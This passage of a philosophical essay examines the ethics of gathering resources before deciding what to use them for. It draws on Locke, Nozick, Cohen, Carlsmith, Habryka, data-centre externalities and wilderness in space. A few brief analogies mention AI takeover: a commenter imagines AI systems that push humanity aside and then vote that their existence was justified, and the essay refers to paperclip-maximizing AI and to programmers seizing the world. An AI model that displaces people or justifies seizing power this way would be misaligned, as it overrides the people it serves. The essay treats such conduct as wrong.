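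The race might involve a great deal of suffering, for example. In Hanson's model, only one of a colony's seeds survives on average, and he says a seed might contain a single mind or the information for trillions. A reader of Shulman's post asked whether a probe that runs out of energy might feel something like starvation. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so even very unhappy ones would weigh little against the lives that came later. That is a good answer for someone who adds up happiness and suffering, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to create a suffering mind as a tool, however much happiness follows.

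### Waste that some competitors want

In his talk, Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. Wei Dai gave a simple model of this, in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning part of what they own. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts they burn. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and gets half of the second, so each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. If both had burned the same tiny amount, they would still have split the second galaxy equally, and each would have finished with almost a whole galaxy.

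Both players want to avoid this waste, so an agreement they trust can prevent it. Arms races have the same structure, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

Locust-like values cause the second problem. Suppose one of the players in Wei Dai's model is a Locust and burns its entire half-galaxy. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. That player can't negotiate a better result, because a truce would save resources that the Locust doesn't want to keep. Carlsmith compares this to cooperating with a leopard. He thinks the only solution is to stop such values from arising or becoming powerful, and he finds the control this would require frightening.

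This matters even if nobody designs a Locust. Carlsmith notes that agents may compete slightly better if they begin to want money or territory for its own sake. Aristotle saw this confusion in traders. An audience member pointed out that people would meet half-Locusts long before complete ones, and Carlsmith replied that the same reasoning would apply to half-Locusts, but less strongly.

Carlsmith also questions how bad a world of Locusts would be, and regrets the name because it makes them sound like pests. They would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself, many of them would be conscious. They might find cooperation useful, although he doubts this would make them kind to the weak. Their world might also be a changing ecosystem full of different strategies rather than endless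 copies of one thing. He suggests people might feel about it roughly as they now feel about wild nature, which has good and bad sides. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so he does not recommend letting competition run freely.

One commenter on the talk was less worried. He put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring Locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. He argued that distances are so great that whoever reaches a place first could protect it with a small part of its resources, though he acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge an attack. He considered two other dangers comparable to Locusts. A race to launch probes might penalise people who want to reflect first, and someone with few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical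 change in the structure of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

If he is right about defence, the slower cooperative can probably keep its fields, and a person with a satiable view can keep her twenty galaxies. But this does not protect places that people have deliberately left unowned. An empty star has no defenders, and the easier defence is, the harder it is to get the star back from whoever takes it.

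### A contest without a fixed total

Taylor's proof, which supports the 99-to-1 argument, requires that the players' shares add up to a fixed total. Wei Dai argued that the total is not fixed in real contests, particularly technological races, and that this can favour the reckless.

Two projects, A and B, are racing to build a dangerous technology, and at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3. If both fail, perhaps because the technology destroys everything, each gets 0. They differ only in how much they value the other's victory. A values B's victory at 2, since at least somebody survives to use the technology, while B values A's victory at 0.

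A moves first. It can surrender, wait or take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A waits, B gets the same three options, with the 60% chance now in B's favour. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would gamble, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and waiting is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so its options are worth:

| A's choice | Expected value to A |
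|---|---|
| Gamble | 1.8 |
| Wait, after which B gambles | 1.2 |
| Surrender | 2 |

A surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. The projects have equally powerful technology and A moved first, but A loses because it cares what happens if it does not win. A cannot copy B's threat to ruin everything, because such a threat is believable only from someone who does not much mind the ruin.

Ryan Greenblatt, the commenter who used the 80% figure, disagreed about how often this matters. He thought that if people could build AI systems that reliably served them, the contest for distant resources would be close to constant-sum, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. He also expected negotiation to prevent most waste. Wei Dai replied that negotiation does not remove the problem. In the example, the more considerate project loses even though nothing is wasted and neither project gambles.

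The example depends on its numbers. If A valued B's victory at 1.7 instead of 2, it would gamble. But the example does show that a group can be at a disadvantage because it cares about the world as a whole, even if it has no objection to gathering resources.

### Whether a disadvantage is a moral objection

The claims so far are predictions. Hanson says he is neither praising nor criticising the future he describes, and he points out that a group might be happy to lose the race if it thinks winning would require too great a sacrifice. Members of the slower cooperative could say the same, since they chose their holidays and their birds knowing that they would grow more slowly, and they have had both for five centuries.

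The members of the slower cooperative need more than the prediction to have a complaint. They need to show that someone has treated them unfairly or taken something from them. If the faster cooperative buys the marsh that supplies the reserve with water, they may have a good case, but their complaint would be about the marsh and would be just as strong if the two cooperatives had grown at the same rate. They could also complain that their ideas have lost influence without anyone showing that they were wrong. The fact that a belief slows growth is not evidence against it, so a 1% difference in growth doesn't help settle whether birds matter.

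An advocate of acquiring first can answer that this has always happened. Celibate orders have left fewer descendants than farming families, and nobody thinks that the farmers wronged them. Rawls accepted that any society will make some ways of life harder to sustain. This is a good reply to the charge of unfairness, but the advocate has also claimed that gathering resources leaves every view as well placed as before. That claim is false if competition predictably leaves some views worse placed, even if it does so fairly. If the two cooperatives meet after 500 years to decide what their wealth is for, and each has votes in proportion to what it owns, the members who love birds will have less than 1% of the votes.

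The advocate could propose counting people instead of wealth, or giving every view an equal hearing. Either would help, but the faster cooperative would have to give up power it had already won, and by then it might have many reasons to refuse. The advocate could also say that others will race anyway, so people who hold back will lose influence without saving anything. If that is true, it may justify joining the race, but it is an argument from necessity, and someone who accepts it has admitted that the race favours some values over others.

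## The rights of people who are displaced

If the faster cooperative bought and drained the marsh that waters the bird reserve, members of the slower one could object that they had lost something they used, and ask what right anyone had to take it. Their complaint would have nothing to do with growth rates. A group that gathers resources on a large scale will often face this complaint, because most easily reached resources already matter to somebody.

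A hypothetical company gathers flexible influence in three places before deciding what to use it for. It sends robots to mine an asteroid that nobody has visited. It fences a hillside where forty families have grazed sheep for generations without a deed. In a farming valley with ten flour mills, it buys nine, each from a willing seller.

### Enough, and as good

The philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) gives the best-known account of how anyone can come to own what nobody owned before. Locke held that God gave the earth to humanity in common. But someone who gathers acorns in the woods must own them before they can do him any good, and he would starve if he first had to get everyone's permission. Locke argued that since the gatherer owns his labour, he comes to own what he mixes it with.

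Locke set two limits on what a person may take from the commons. First, there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others". A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because a whole river of the same water remains. Second, a person may take only what he can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that belongs to others.

The second limit is a problem for people who want to gather now and decide later. Locke thought that people come to own land by using it. In his view, if someone encloses a field and lets the grass rot, the field still counts as waste, and anybody else may take it. A company that fences a hillside before deciding how to use it therefore has a weak claim to it. It would do better to hold money, because gold does not rot, and Locke believed that people tacitly agreed to larger fortunes when they agreed to give gold a value.

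The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that labour could settle what a person owns. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea gains the sea or loses the juice. He concluded that the important question was whether taking a thing makes other people worse off.

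Read strictly, Locke's first limit seems to rule out private property in anything that can run out. Suppose 26 people, A to Z, each want a plot and there are only 25. If Y takes the last one, Z gets nothing, so Y may not take it. But then X may not take the second-last plot, because that would leave Y with no plot that Y may take. The same reasoning applies to everyone before X, so even A may not take a plot.

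To stop it, Nozick distinguished two things that Z might lose: the chance to acquire a plot, and the freedom to use land that was open to everyone. His condition protects only the second. A person may take an unowned thing if those who can no longer use it freely end up no worse off than if it had stayed open to all. The person taking it can meet this condition by compensating them for their loss.

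Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, gives the example of someone who encloses a public beach, picks up the litter every night and charges a dollar a day. If every visitor would rather pay a dollar for the clean beach than use the dirty one for free, the enclosure meets Nozick's condition.

That test is usually easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick never specified the baseline carefully, but that it must be something like how well off a person would have been if all natural resources had remained in common. Almost anyone in a modern economy is better off than that.

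### An asteroid, a hillside and nine mills

The two conditions give different answers in the company's three cases:

| | Locke's condition | Nozick's condition |
|---|---|---|
| One asteroid among millions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Every asteroid within reach | Forbidden | Allowed at first, with a claim that weakens over time |
| The hillside | Forbidden without the families' consent, if their grazing counts as use | Allowed with enough compensation |
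| Nine of the ten mills | No clear objection | Allowed |

Mining one asteroid is like drinking from the river. Taking all of them is not, and the acquire-first strategy tells each group to gather as much as it can. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply. At first this harms nobody, since without the discovery people would have had no medicine anyway. But as the years pass it becomes likelier that others would have found it too, so Nozick suggested that there might be a limit on the finder's right, for example on leaving it to heirs. He defended time limits on patents in the same way. By that reasoning, a company that reaches the asteroids fifty years before anyone else could claim fifty years' advantage, but not permanent ownership. This is a serious restriction on a strategy whose purpose is to secure resources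 for the very long run, and it applies even where nobody lives. (Treaties on outer space may restrict the company further.)

The hillside is a harder case because the answer depends on whether it already belongs to someone. Locke's text supports both answers. He thought nobody could enclose an English common without the consent of all the commoners, because they held it jointly under the law. But he described the interior of America as vacant and its uncultivated woods as waste. Locke thought an Indian who killed a deer owned the deer, but he did not infer that the hunter owned any of the forest where he hunted.

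Locke also argued that enclosure benefits everybody. By his estimate, ten cultivated acres yield at least as much as a hundred wild ones, so a farmer who lives off ten has in effect given ninety acres to humanity. This holds only while the ninety acres stay open. Once other farmers fence those too, a hunter who needed a hundred acres has none, and he gets none of the larger harvest unless somebody gives or sells it to him.

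Nozick fairly objected that people who believe a group jointly owns the land where it lives also have to explain how it came to own it, and why people living elsewhere have no equal claim. The forty families can answer that they were there first, that they look after the pasture and that their lives depend on it. These are good answers, but the company could also say that it was first to its asteroid and looks after it.

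Neither condition does much to protect the farmers who depend on the mills. Suppose they used to get $200 a tonne for their wheat because ten millers competed for it, and now they get $150. If there were no mills, the wheat would be worth $100 to them. They have lost a quarter of their income but are still well above Nozick's baseline.

Nozick thought that no one may acquire all the drinkable water in the world, whether by taking it or by buying it. If every other water hole in a desert dries up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing wrong. But this limit applies only when people would otherwise fall below the baseline. Nozick expected that to happen almost never, since the remaining owners of something scarce raise their prices as a buyer acquires more of it.

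Each of the ten millers agreed to sell to the company, and the farmers had no right to stop them. But the farmers can no longer turn down a bad offer and go to another miller. Someone could give them that choice again by building an eleventh mill. If the company also owns every good site on the river, nobody can, even though every sale was voluntary.

### What wages cannot repay

Nozick's condition allows the company to fence the hillside if it pays the families enough. Suppose each family made $10,000 a year from its sheep and now earns $15,000 working for the company as shepherds. Their income has risen by half, but a manager now decides when to move the flock, which the families used to decide themselves.

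Cohen described this problem using a world with two people, A and B, who both live off common land. To add numbers to his example, suppose each grows 100 bushels of wheat a year. A then takes all the land and offers B 110 bushels to work on it. B has to accept, because there is nowhere else to farm. A organises the work well and keeps 150 bushels. Measured in wheat, B is better off, so Nozick's condition is met. But B now works under A's command, and Cohen thought it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about people running their own lives, tended to leave this out.

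Cohen then set independence aside and argued that Nozick's condition is too weak even if only wheat matters. B might have been just as good an organiser, and if B had taken the land first, B would have had the 150 bushels and A the 110. The condition compares A's taking the land only with nobody's taking it, so it favours whoever moves first. Cohen suggested that B may have held back out of regard for A, in which case A gains from being more ruthless. Under the acquire-first strategy, too, people who hesitate to take what their neighbours are using will end up working for people who do not hesitate.

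There is a good reply to part of this. If we compare the result with every alternative, we can nearly always find one that would have been better for B. Cohen accepted this. He thought it almost certain that every economic system, capitalist or not, would leave somebody worse off than some reasonable alternative would have, so requiring that nobody be worse off in this way would rule out every system. A critic of large-scale acquisition therefore cannot simply require that everyone do as well as they would have under their best alternative.

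The point about independence still holds, because it concerns how to measure what B has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by distinguishing two ways of protecting a right. Under a liability rule, others may cross the boundary as long as they pay for the damage, while under a property rule they must get the owner's agreement first. Nozick's condition on acquisition works like a liability rule. But elsewhere in his theory he argued that the best way to determine the compensation someone is due is to negotiate with them beforehand, because that shows what they would accept.

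If a family would have given up its independence for no less than $40,000 a year, then $15,000 does not compensate it, however large the rise looks in the accounts. Another family might have been glad to leave for $12,000, and some might have refused any amount. The company cannot know which family is which without asking, and it will not get an honest bargain from people who have already lost their pasture.

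An outsider who judges the exchange only by income has taken a side in a moral disagreement. A shepherd who thinks a good life means answering to nobody will judge it differently from one who wants his children to go to university. If the outsider calls both of them compensated because they are richer, he assumes that goods can make up for any loss.

Advocates of gathering first sometimes expect advanced AI to make everyone so rich that compensation will be cheap. This could help displaced people, but abundance does not by itself give them bargaining power, so the form of compensation matters. A family that receives other pasture outright, or an income that nobody can withdraw, may be as independent as before. Higher wages, or a generous allowance that the company can stop, would leave it dependent on the company.

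Cohen also argued that Nozick treats consent inconsistently. Nozick would not let a state tax someone to pay for health insurance without their agreement, even if they gained from it. But he would let A enclose the common against B's will as long as B did not lose. If the first is wrong because the person did not consent, it is hard to see why the second is acceptable. Replying that the land was there for anyone to take assumes the point in dispute. If two people own a house together, one of them cannot wall off a third of it and keep it, even if what remains is worth more than the other's share was before. Whether the world is jointly owned, like that house, or open for anyone to take is a moral question, and a company that starts fencing off parts of it is already acting on an answer.

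Treating everything as jointly owned is not neutral either. Cohen pointed out that people can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so if they needed everybody's permission to use it, they would hardly be in charge of themselves. But the families want a say only about the hillside they live on.

### Becoming like the AI that people fear

Carlsmith uses "boundaries" broadly, to mean all the lines that settle who may decide about what, including people's property, bodies, homes and countries. In the essay with the paperclip-loving sect, he argues that respect for such boundaries is a large part of human ethics, and that people who worry about AI often forget this.

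Carlsmith observes that a utilitarian with enough power would in theory have the same reason as a paperclip-maximizing AI to kill everyone, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn matter into happiness. If decent people would refuse to do that, it cannot be only because they want something better than paperclips. They also give weight to what others want, including others whose aims they find pointless.

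Carlsmith asks us to imagine aliens who discover that they are about to create us. He thinks we should try to be agents they would not need to fear in the way some people fear a paperclip-making AI. He also imagines a person who wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful aliens who spend everything they have on paperclips and feel little happiness and no suffering. The person could take over their factories and make something better, but Carlsmith thinks the right thing is mostly to leave the aliens alone.

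If humanity expanded without this restraint, it would look to anyone in its way much like the AI it had feared. The people who live on the hillside would not be reassured if the newcomers said they had no fixed goals yet and would reflect carefully once they had the land.

Respect for boundaries does not forbid expansion. Carlsmith supposes that the sect's members are so hard-working and honest that they come to own most of the world's capital. They never break the law, and everyone else is richer because of them and keeps a secure and very large backyard. But they turn most of the reachable universe into paperclips. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from an invasion, closer to one country beating another to empty territory. He adds that, for anyone who respects boundaries, it matters a great deal that the territory really is empty, and he admits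 that the comparison with colonialism is not far off.

A footnote in the same essay contains what may be the best argument against deciding later. A man's mother is drowning, and he can either save her or ask a genie what he ought to do. If he asks, the genie may reply that he should have saved her, but by then she has drowned. Carlsmith is discussing programmers who could take over the world and then use an AI to work out what they would want on reflection. They might learn that they should not have taken it over. Many human values concern who may hold power and how they may get it, so people can violate those values by acquiring the means to discover them. Similarly, the company could reflect for a thousand years and conclude that it should have asked the forty families, but they would no longer be there to ask.

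An advocate can object that boundaries are not themselves neutral, and Carlsmith agrees. He also leaves open how far a society may tax its richest members and whether wild animals have rights to their territory, among other questions. And a minimal version of this ethic could permit a dreadful future in which people gradually lose their property through legal sales until nobody who cares about love or beauty owns anything.

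An essay on the blog No Set Gauge builds on Carlsmith's and adds two difficulties. Somebody has to enforce the boundaries, and whoever has the power to do so becomes a target for everyone who wants that power. And if all voluntary dealings are allowed, some people may grow strong enough to ignore other people's rights. The company with nine mills has broken no boundary, but if it keeps growing, the farmers' rights may come to depend on its goodwill. A person who cares about boundaries therefore has reason to worry about lawful accumulation too.

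### Two posts about conquest

In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published two posts on successive days drawing opposite lessons. The first, *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, opens with a wise king whose realm prospers so much that neighbouring peoples overthrow their own rulers to join it. Growth makes the kingdom safer from invaders but not from traitors, and a rival noble poisons the king, beheads his opponents and rules everyone harshly. Habryka tells similar stories about a scientific field and a protest movement. He concludes that people who plan to concentrate power for a good cause should first work out how to protect it from corruption and enemies, and that otherwise it may be better to leave many small things small.

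Habryka presented this as advice to ambitious people, and much of it was about his own doubts over the AI safety movement, but the story also illustrates a problem with consent. The neighbouring peoples agreed to live under the wise king but never under the noble, and they could not withdraw their consent once the king was dead. Similarly, under the acquire-first strategy, even people who willingly give resources to a group they trust are also giving them to whoever controls the group by the time it has finished reflecting.

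Many readers took the post as a general warning against gathering power, so Habryka defended the principle "Let goodness conquer all that it can defend" in the second post. He thought it too easy to admire innocence, since a person who avoids blame by conquering nothing may also build nothing and protect no one. He tested the principle on the hardest case he could find, the European colonisation of North America.

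He wrote that he was glad it had happened, despite the Trail of Tears (the forced removal of the Cherokee and other nations in the 1830s), the smallpox, the looting and the rapes, because it produced the United States and helped democracy last. He did not call the atrocities just. He thought that the colonists could have behaved far better, and that people at the time might have done the most good by holding them to account. He also thought it plausible, though he doubted it, that stopping the first colonists would have led to something better still. His claim compared abandoning the whole project with letting it continue. If letting it continue was right even there, people who see serious wrongs in an otherwise valuable project should hesitate to abandon it.

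The argument has some force as advice to people inside an institution. Nearly every large human achievement has involved wrongdoing, and a rule that decent people should quit at the first sign of it would leave institutions in the control of the least scrupulous. Habryka also suggested comparing societies by asking people which they would rather live in, a method that does not simply assume one society is superior.

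Some commenters on the post objected that the winners were judging the experiment, since most of the people who might have called it a failure had died in it, along with their families. One commenter imagined AI systems that push humanity aside and then hold a poll, in which trillions of them agree that the world is better for their existence. Nobody would think the vote justified what they had done. Another asked what a native person at the time would have said.

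A second objection was that a better outcome does not justify the act that led to it. If somebody murdered all the unhappy people in a country, its inhabitants would be happier than before, but the murders would still have been wrong.

Others replied that the good results did not depend on the conquest. They argued that Europeans would have reached America eventually but could have traded and settled more peacefully, though one commenter accepted that diseases would have killed great numbers of people even if every visitor had meant well. They added that democratic ideas also had roots in France and classical antiquity, and that westward expansion did little to advance them. Once the thirteen colonies were independent, they argued, the next great step towards freedom was to abolish their own slavery, which did not require more land. Habryka answered that he could not see how comparably good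 results would have happened without the United States getting to use the land.

Nobody can settle that last dispute with much confidence, since it depends on how history would have gone otherwise, but the second objection does not depend on it. Even Nozick's condition, the more lenient of the two, is enough to condemn the colonisation. A Cherokee farmer who died on the march west was far worse off than if no settler had ever come, and the prosperity of millions of later Americans does not compensate that farmer. Anyone who says the colonisation was worth it has to add up gains and losses across different people and judge by the total. This aggregative judgment may be correct, but people who defend a strategy that relies on it cannot also claim that the strategy suits every moral view.

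Habryka's principle is that *goodness* should conquer, which creates an additional problem for advocates of acquiring first. People who follow the principle have to know what is good and have reason to think they represent it, but the acquire-first strategy is for people who have postponed that question. They cannot justify displacing anyone by the good use they will make of the land, because they do not yet know how they will use it.

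Past wrongs also shaped how resources are now divided. Nozick recognised that the history of almost all property includes theft, enslavement or fraud, and thought that justice might require rough payments to groups whose members are probably worse off as a result. The 99-to-1 argument starts from each group's present share of resources and is meant to preserve it. If the plan succeeds, the descendants of people who were dispossessed of a continent will receive the same small percentage of the galaxies that they now hold of the earth.

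### Who agreed to the AI build-out

The current construction of data centres shows how gathering resources affects people who have no part in it. Computing power is one of the most flexible resources, and anyone who wants AI systems to gather influence on their behalf will need a great deal of it. The companies building the data centres do have plans for them, so they are not putting off every question of purpose.

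Memory chips are an example. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. It expects shipments of both phones and computers to fall by about 14% that year and to fall again in 2027. It forecasts about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

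Buyers of cheap phones have no strong claim under either Locke's condition or Nozick's. The chip makers own their chips and chose to sell them to somebody else. Nozick expressly excluded losses from ordinary competition, and it would be hard to run an economy in which people needed their rivals' consent to outbid them. High prices may also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which would end the shortage. Still, most people who buy a phone for less than $200 cannot afford a better one. They are bidding against some of the richest companies in the world, and nobody asked them whether the trade was worthwhile.

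Electricity is a stronger case, because most households cannot choose another grid. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of the largest electricity market in the United States, estimated in *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction* (2025) that keeping enough power stations available for one year would have cost about $5.4 billion without existing and expected data centres. The actual cost was $14.7 billion, which customers across thirteen states and Washington, DC, share.

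Data centres do not necessarily raise their neighbours' bills. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) found that in recent years average prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. A grid has large fixed costs, which it can spread over more sales when demand grows. The effect of a new data centre on its neighbours therefore depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and, if it does not, on who pays for new lines and power stations. A regulator can require the data centre's owner to pay. If the regulator spreads the cost over everyone's bills instead, households help to buy an asset that belongs to someone else.

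The comparison to Locke's river is almost exact for water. Suppose a town's aquifer refills at 10 million litres a day and the residents use 8 million. A data centre that takes 1 million litres a day leaves enough for the residents. If it takes 4 million, the water level falls every year and the shallowest wells run dry first. *AI Is Draining Water From Areas That Need It Most* (Bloomberg News, 2025) found that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned in the United States since 2022 were in places where water was already scarce. This is evidence of where the risk lies, but it doesn't show how many wells have failed, because some data centres use very little water.

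Each of these projects had the consent of the landowner who sold the site, the utility that signed the contract and, usually, the local officials who approved it. Residents can vote those officials out, so they have given a kind of indirect consent, and many may welcome the tax revenue. But that consent means little if residents learn the terms only after the officials have signed, or if the people harmed live in another county and have no vote there. A household that draws water from a shallow well is in much the same position as the families on the hillside. It can accept compensation after the well runs dry, but it would have had a better bargain, and a real choice, if someone had asked for its consent before the drilling began.

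## Animals, other life and untouched places

The household with the shallow well could have bargained if somebody had asked it, but nobody can bargain with the frogs and otters that depend on the same groundwater, or with a canyon.

Suppose a company buys a marsh and lists what it now owns: 300 hectares of land, two million tonnes of peat and enough water to cool a data centre. Every entry describes the marsh by what somebody could do with it, which is all the word "resource" means. That description works well for many purposes, but it omits the otters, which can be hungry or frightened, and the mosses, which have grown there for eight thousand years. It also omits whatever makes this marsh different from any other.

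People might object to the list because they care about sentient beings, which can feel pleasure or pain. Others might object because they think living things matter even if they feel nothing, or because they value places without life. To compare these concerns, suppose the company also wants a pool of brine beneath the surface of Mars that contains microbes (nobody has found one), a great Martian canyon and an ordinary asteroid.

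| | Concern for sentient beings | Concern for all life | Concern for lifeless places |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marsh | Objects to harming the animals | Objects to destroying the plants too | Adds little |
| The brine pool | No objection | Strong objection, especially if such life is rare | Some objection |
| The canyon | No objection | No objection if a search finds no life | Objects to quarrying it |
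| The asteroid | No objection | No objection | Little or none |

### What each concern would forbid

The first concern has the most support. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) briefly surveys the ethics of extraterrestrial life, where positions range from protecting all life to the majority view that only sentient beings have moral status in themselves. Someone who thinks animals have rights that no benefit can outweigh would forbid the company to drain the marsh while otters depend on it. Someone who weighs animals' suffering against human gains would only regulate the company, perhaps by making it move the otters first. Nozick recommended finding fair terms by negotiating beforehand, but on either view the company can't do this with otters.

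Microbes are a harder case, since few people feel guilty about taking an antibiotic. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life*, asks readers to compare a universe containing only a sterile planet with one containing only a planet of simple life. He thinks the second is better, even with nobody there to enjoy it, and concludes that people should not endanger any life in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa "without compelling need". A commenter, Garret Merriam, disagreed because he thinks a thing can be valuable only to or for someone. Another suggested that alien microbes matter because they are rare, which would explain why scientists could kill a few as samples but not all of them, and why the thousandth planet of microbes would matter less than the first.

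If a rule allows acquisition only for a compelling need, people who acquire first and decide on values later will struggle to meet it. Settlers who need Europa's water to survive can say what they need it for, but a group that wants the water in order to have more choices later cannot. The group could say it needs influence to keep up with its rivals, but that reason would justify taking any ocean or marsh, so the rule would no longer protect anything.

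Some scientists have defended stricter rules. Carl Sagan wrote that if Mars has life, even microbes, people should do nothing with the planet. Chris McKay, a planetary scientist at NASA, held that Martian life would have a right to exist and that humans would have to help it spread and diversify, which would take a lot of intervention. The philosopher Kelly Smith calls such views "Mariomania" in The Conversation's *Do no harm to life on Mars*. If scientists had finished studying the microbes, and transforming Mars would greatly benefit humanity, Smith thinks people should compromise where they can and otherwise put humans first. But Smith wants strong precautions at the start, partly because the microbes would be so valuable to science.

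*A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on whether humans should extend life beyond Earth, but general agreement that they should search for existing life first. It cites an estimate that robots could search most of the remaining likely sites for life on Mars at a cost of a few billion dollars, and the principle that people should not erase the planet's record of its past before deciphering it.

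*The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* (Rolston, 1986) defends places where nothing has ever lived. Rolston, an environmental philosopher, thought that asking what other planets are good for stops people from asking whether they are "good in deeper senses". He considered the objection that questions of value make sense only on Earth, so asking about Pluto's value is like asking whether it is 9 p.m. Eastern Standard Time there. He answered that nature's power to create new and varied things is the main value in the universe, and that this power was at work on other planets long before there were people to appreciate the results. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a process that led to valuable things on Earth need not be valuable everywhere it happens.

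Rolston's six rules ask people to respect places that:

- deserve a proper name because of what they are
- show extremes found nowhere else
- preserve a record of the past
- are still active or could become so
- are beautiful
- change how people see the world

He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on one of the Moon's lava plains, but not in the crater Tycho, which has more historical interest. He thought every rock has a little value, but too little to guide decisions. His rules therefore allow people to exploit space, within limits. Lindquist (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that places like Mars have moral status, partly because they are irreplaceable, so transforming them is wrong without a strong enough reason, which he doubts anyone has.

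Current agreements do little to protect untouched places in space. According to UNSW (2024), the geologist Clare Fletcher and colleagues point out that the main international frameworks aim to prevent microbial contamination and promote peaceful cooperation, but do not cover geology or landscapes. Noema's *Does Space Need Environmentalists?* reports that the International Astronomical Union has set up a group to identify places of special scientific value on the Moon.

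### One-eighth of the Solar System

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2018) proposed the one-eighth principle, under which humanity should use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness, as long as economic growth remains exponential. They proposed it for the sake of future people, so a case for leaving most of the Solar System alone need not depend on the value of rocks or microbes.

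They based their arithmetic on iron. World output rose from about half a million tonnes of pig iron around 1800 to half a billion tonnes of steel in 1994. That thousandfold increase is ten doublings in roughly 200 years, or growth of about 3.5% a year. By their estimate, one-eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves, but a millionfold increase takes only 20 doublings. If a space economy grew at the same rate, people would have used one-eighth of the iron after about 400 years, a quarter after 420, half after 440 and all of it after 460.

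Expanding farther into space would not keep resources from running out for long. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but at that rate of growth it would last only about another 60 years.

Elvis and Milligan chose one-eighth because it leaves three doublings, or 60 years, in which to build an economy that needs no new material. A limit of one-sixteenth or one-thirty-second would give more warning, but small errors in the estimated growth rate would then make a large difference to the forecast, and people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm. They also wanted people to adopt the limit before anyone has a large financial interest in breaking it.

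Their argument is prudential, and they say it is not an argument against growth. It relies on duties to people who will live within the next 500 years or so, and the limit could lapse if growth levelled off. Their "wilderness" is simply a place that people may visit and study but not regularly use as a resource. They would also let people use a quarter of one region in exchange for leaving a comparable one untouched, and might count a tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, as double.

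The Martian canyon therefore has no guaranteed protection, because it could fall within the eighth that people use. Elvis and Milligan accept that unique places may need further protection. They say they would need "fictionally extreme" reasons to sacrifice the only known remnant of alien life for some resource.

Not everyone accepts that resources in space could run short. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* quotes Jeff Bezos, founder of the spaceflight company Blue Origin, as saying that moving into the Solar System would give people "unlimited resources" for all practical purposes. It also quotes Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who liked the general idea but thought it too early to put a number on it. Nobody can predict growth over 400 years. Recycling could make the resources last much longer, but faster growth would use them up sooner. At 10% growth a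 year, consumption doubles every 7.3 years, so people would reach one-eighth of the resources in about 150 years and use up the rest in another 22.

These figures are a problem for anyone who plans to keep acquiring resources and reflect later. If people wait until they have used one-eighth before they ask what the resources are for, they have 60 years to agree on an answer and change their whole economy.

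An advocate who hopes to settle other galaxies might readily accept the limit for the Solar System. Elvis and Milligan treat the Solar System as closed because travel to other stars is so difficult. If people do reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars, sparing seven-eighths of the material around one of them would sacrifice almost nothing, even on the proportional view. The advocate would be more likely to disagree if someone proposed the same limit for every star, since on the proportional view that would mean giving up seven-eighths of nearly everything the advocate hoped for.

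### Wilderness or construction site

In *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, Likavčan (2025) doubts that the idea of wilderness suits planets. His main example of the opposing view comes from the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, who built on Rolston's work to propose that people cause no physical or biological harm to any planetary body. Taken literally, this would forbid mining on any planet.

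Likavčan objects that planets have never been isolated. A meteorite from Mars landed in Antarctica. Samples from the asteroid Bennu contain 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses, and comets and meteorites may have brought some of life's ingredients here. Likavčan therefore compares the Solar System to a construction site, with humans among the builders. Sullivan had already answered that human interference violates a planet's value in a way that natural exchanges do not. Likavčan thinks this wrongly separates people from the rest of nature.

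Sullivan's argument is stronger. Landslides bury villages, but that does not make it acceptable for people to do the same, because people can foresee what they are doing and choose otherwise. But Likavčan says that people have a duty to choose responsibly, so he is not using the comparison to excuse exploitation. He also says that "conservation is construction", since a nature reserve exists only because someone drew a boundary and enforces it.

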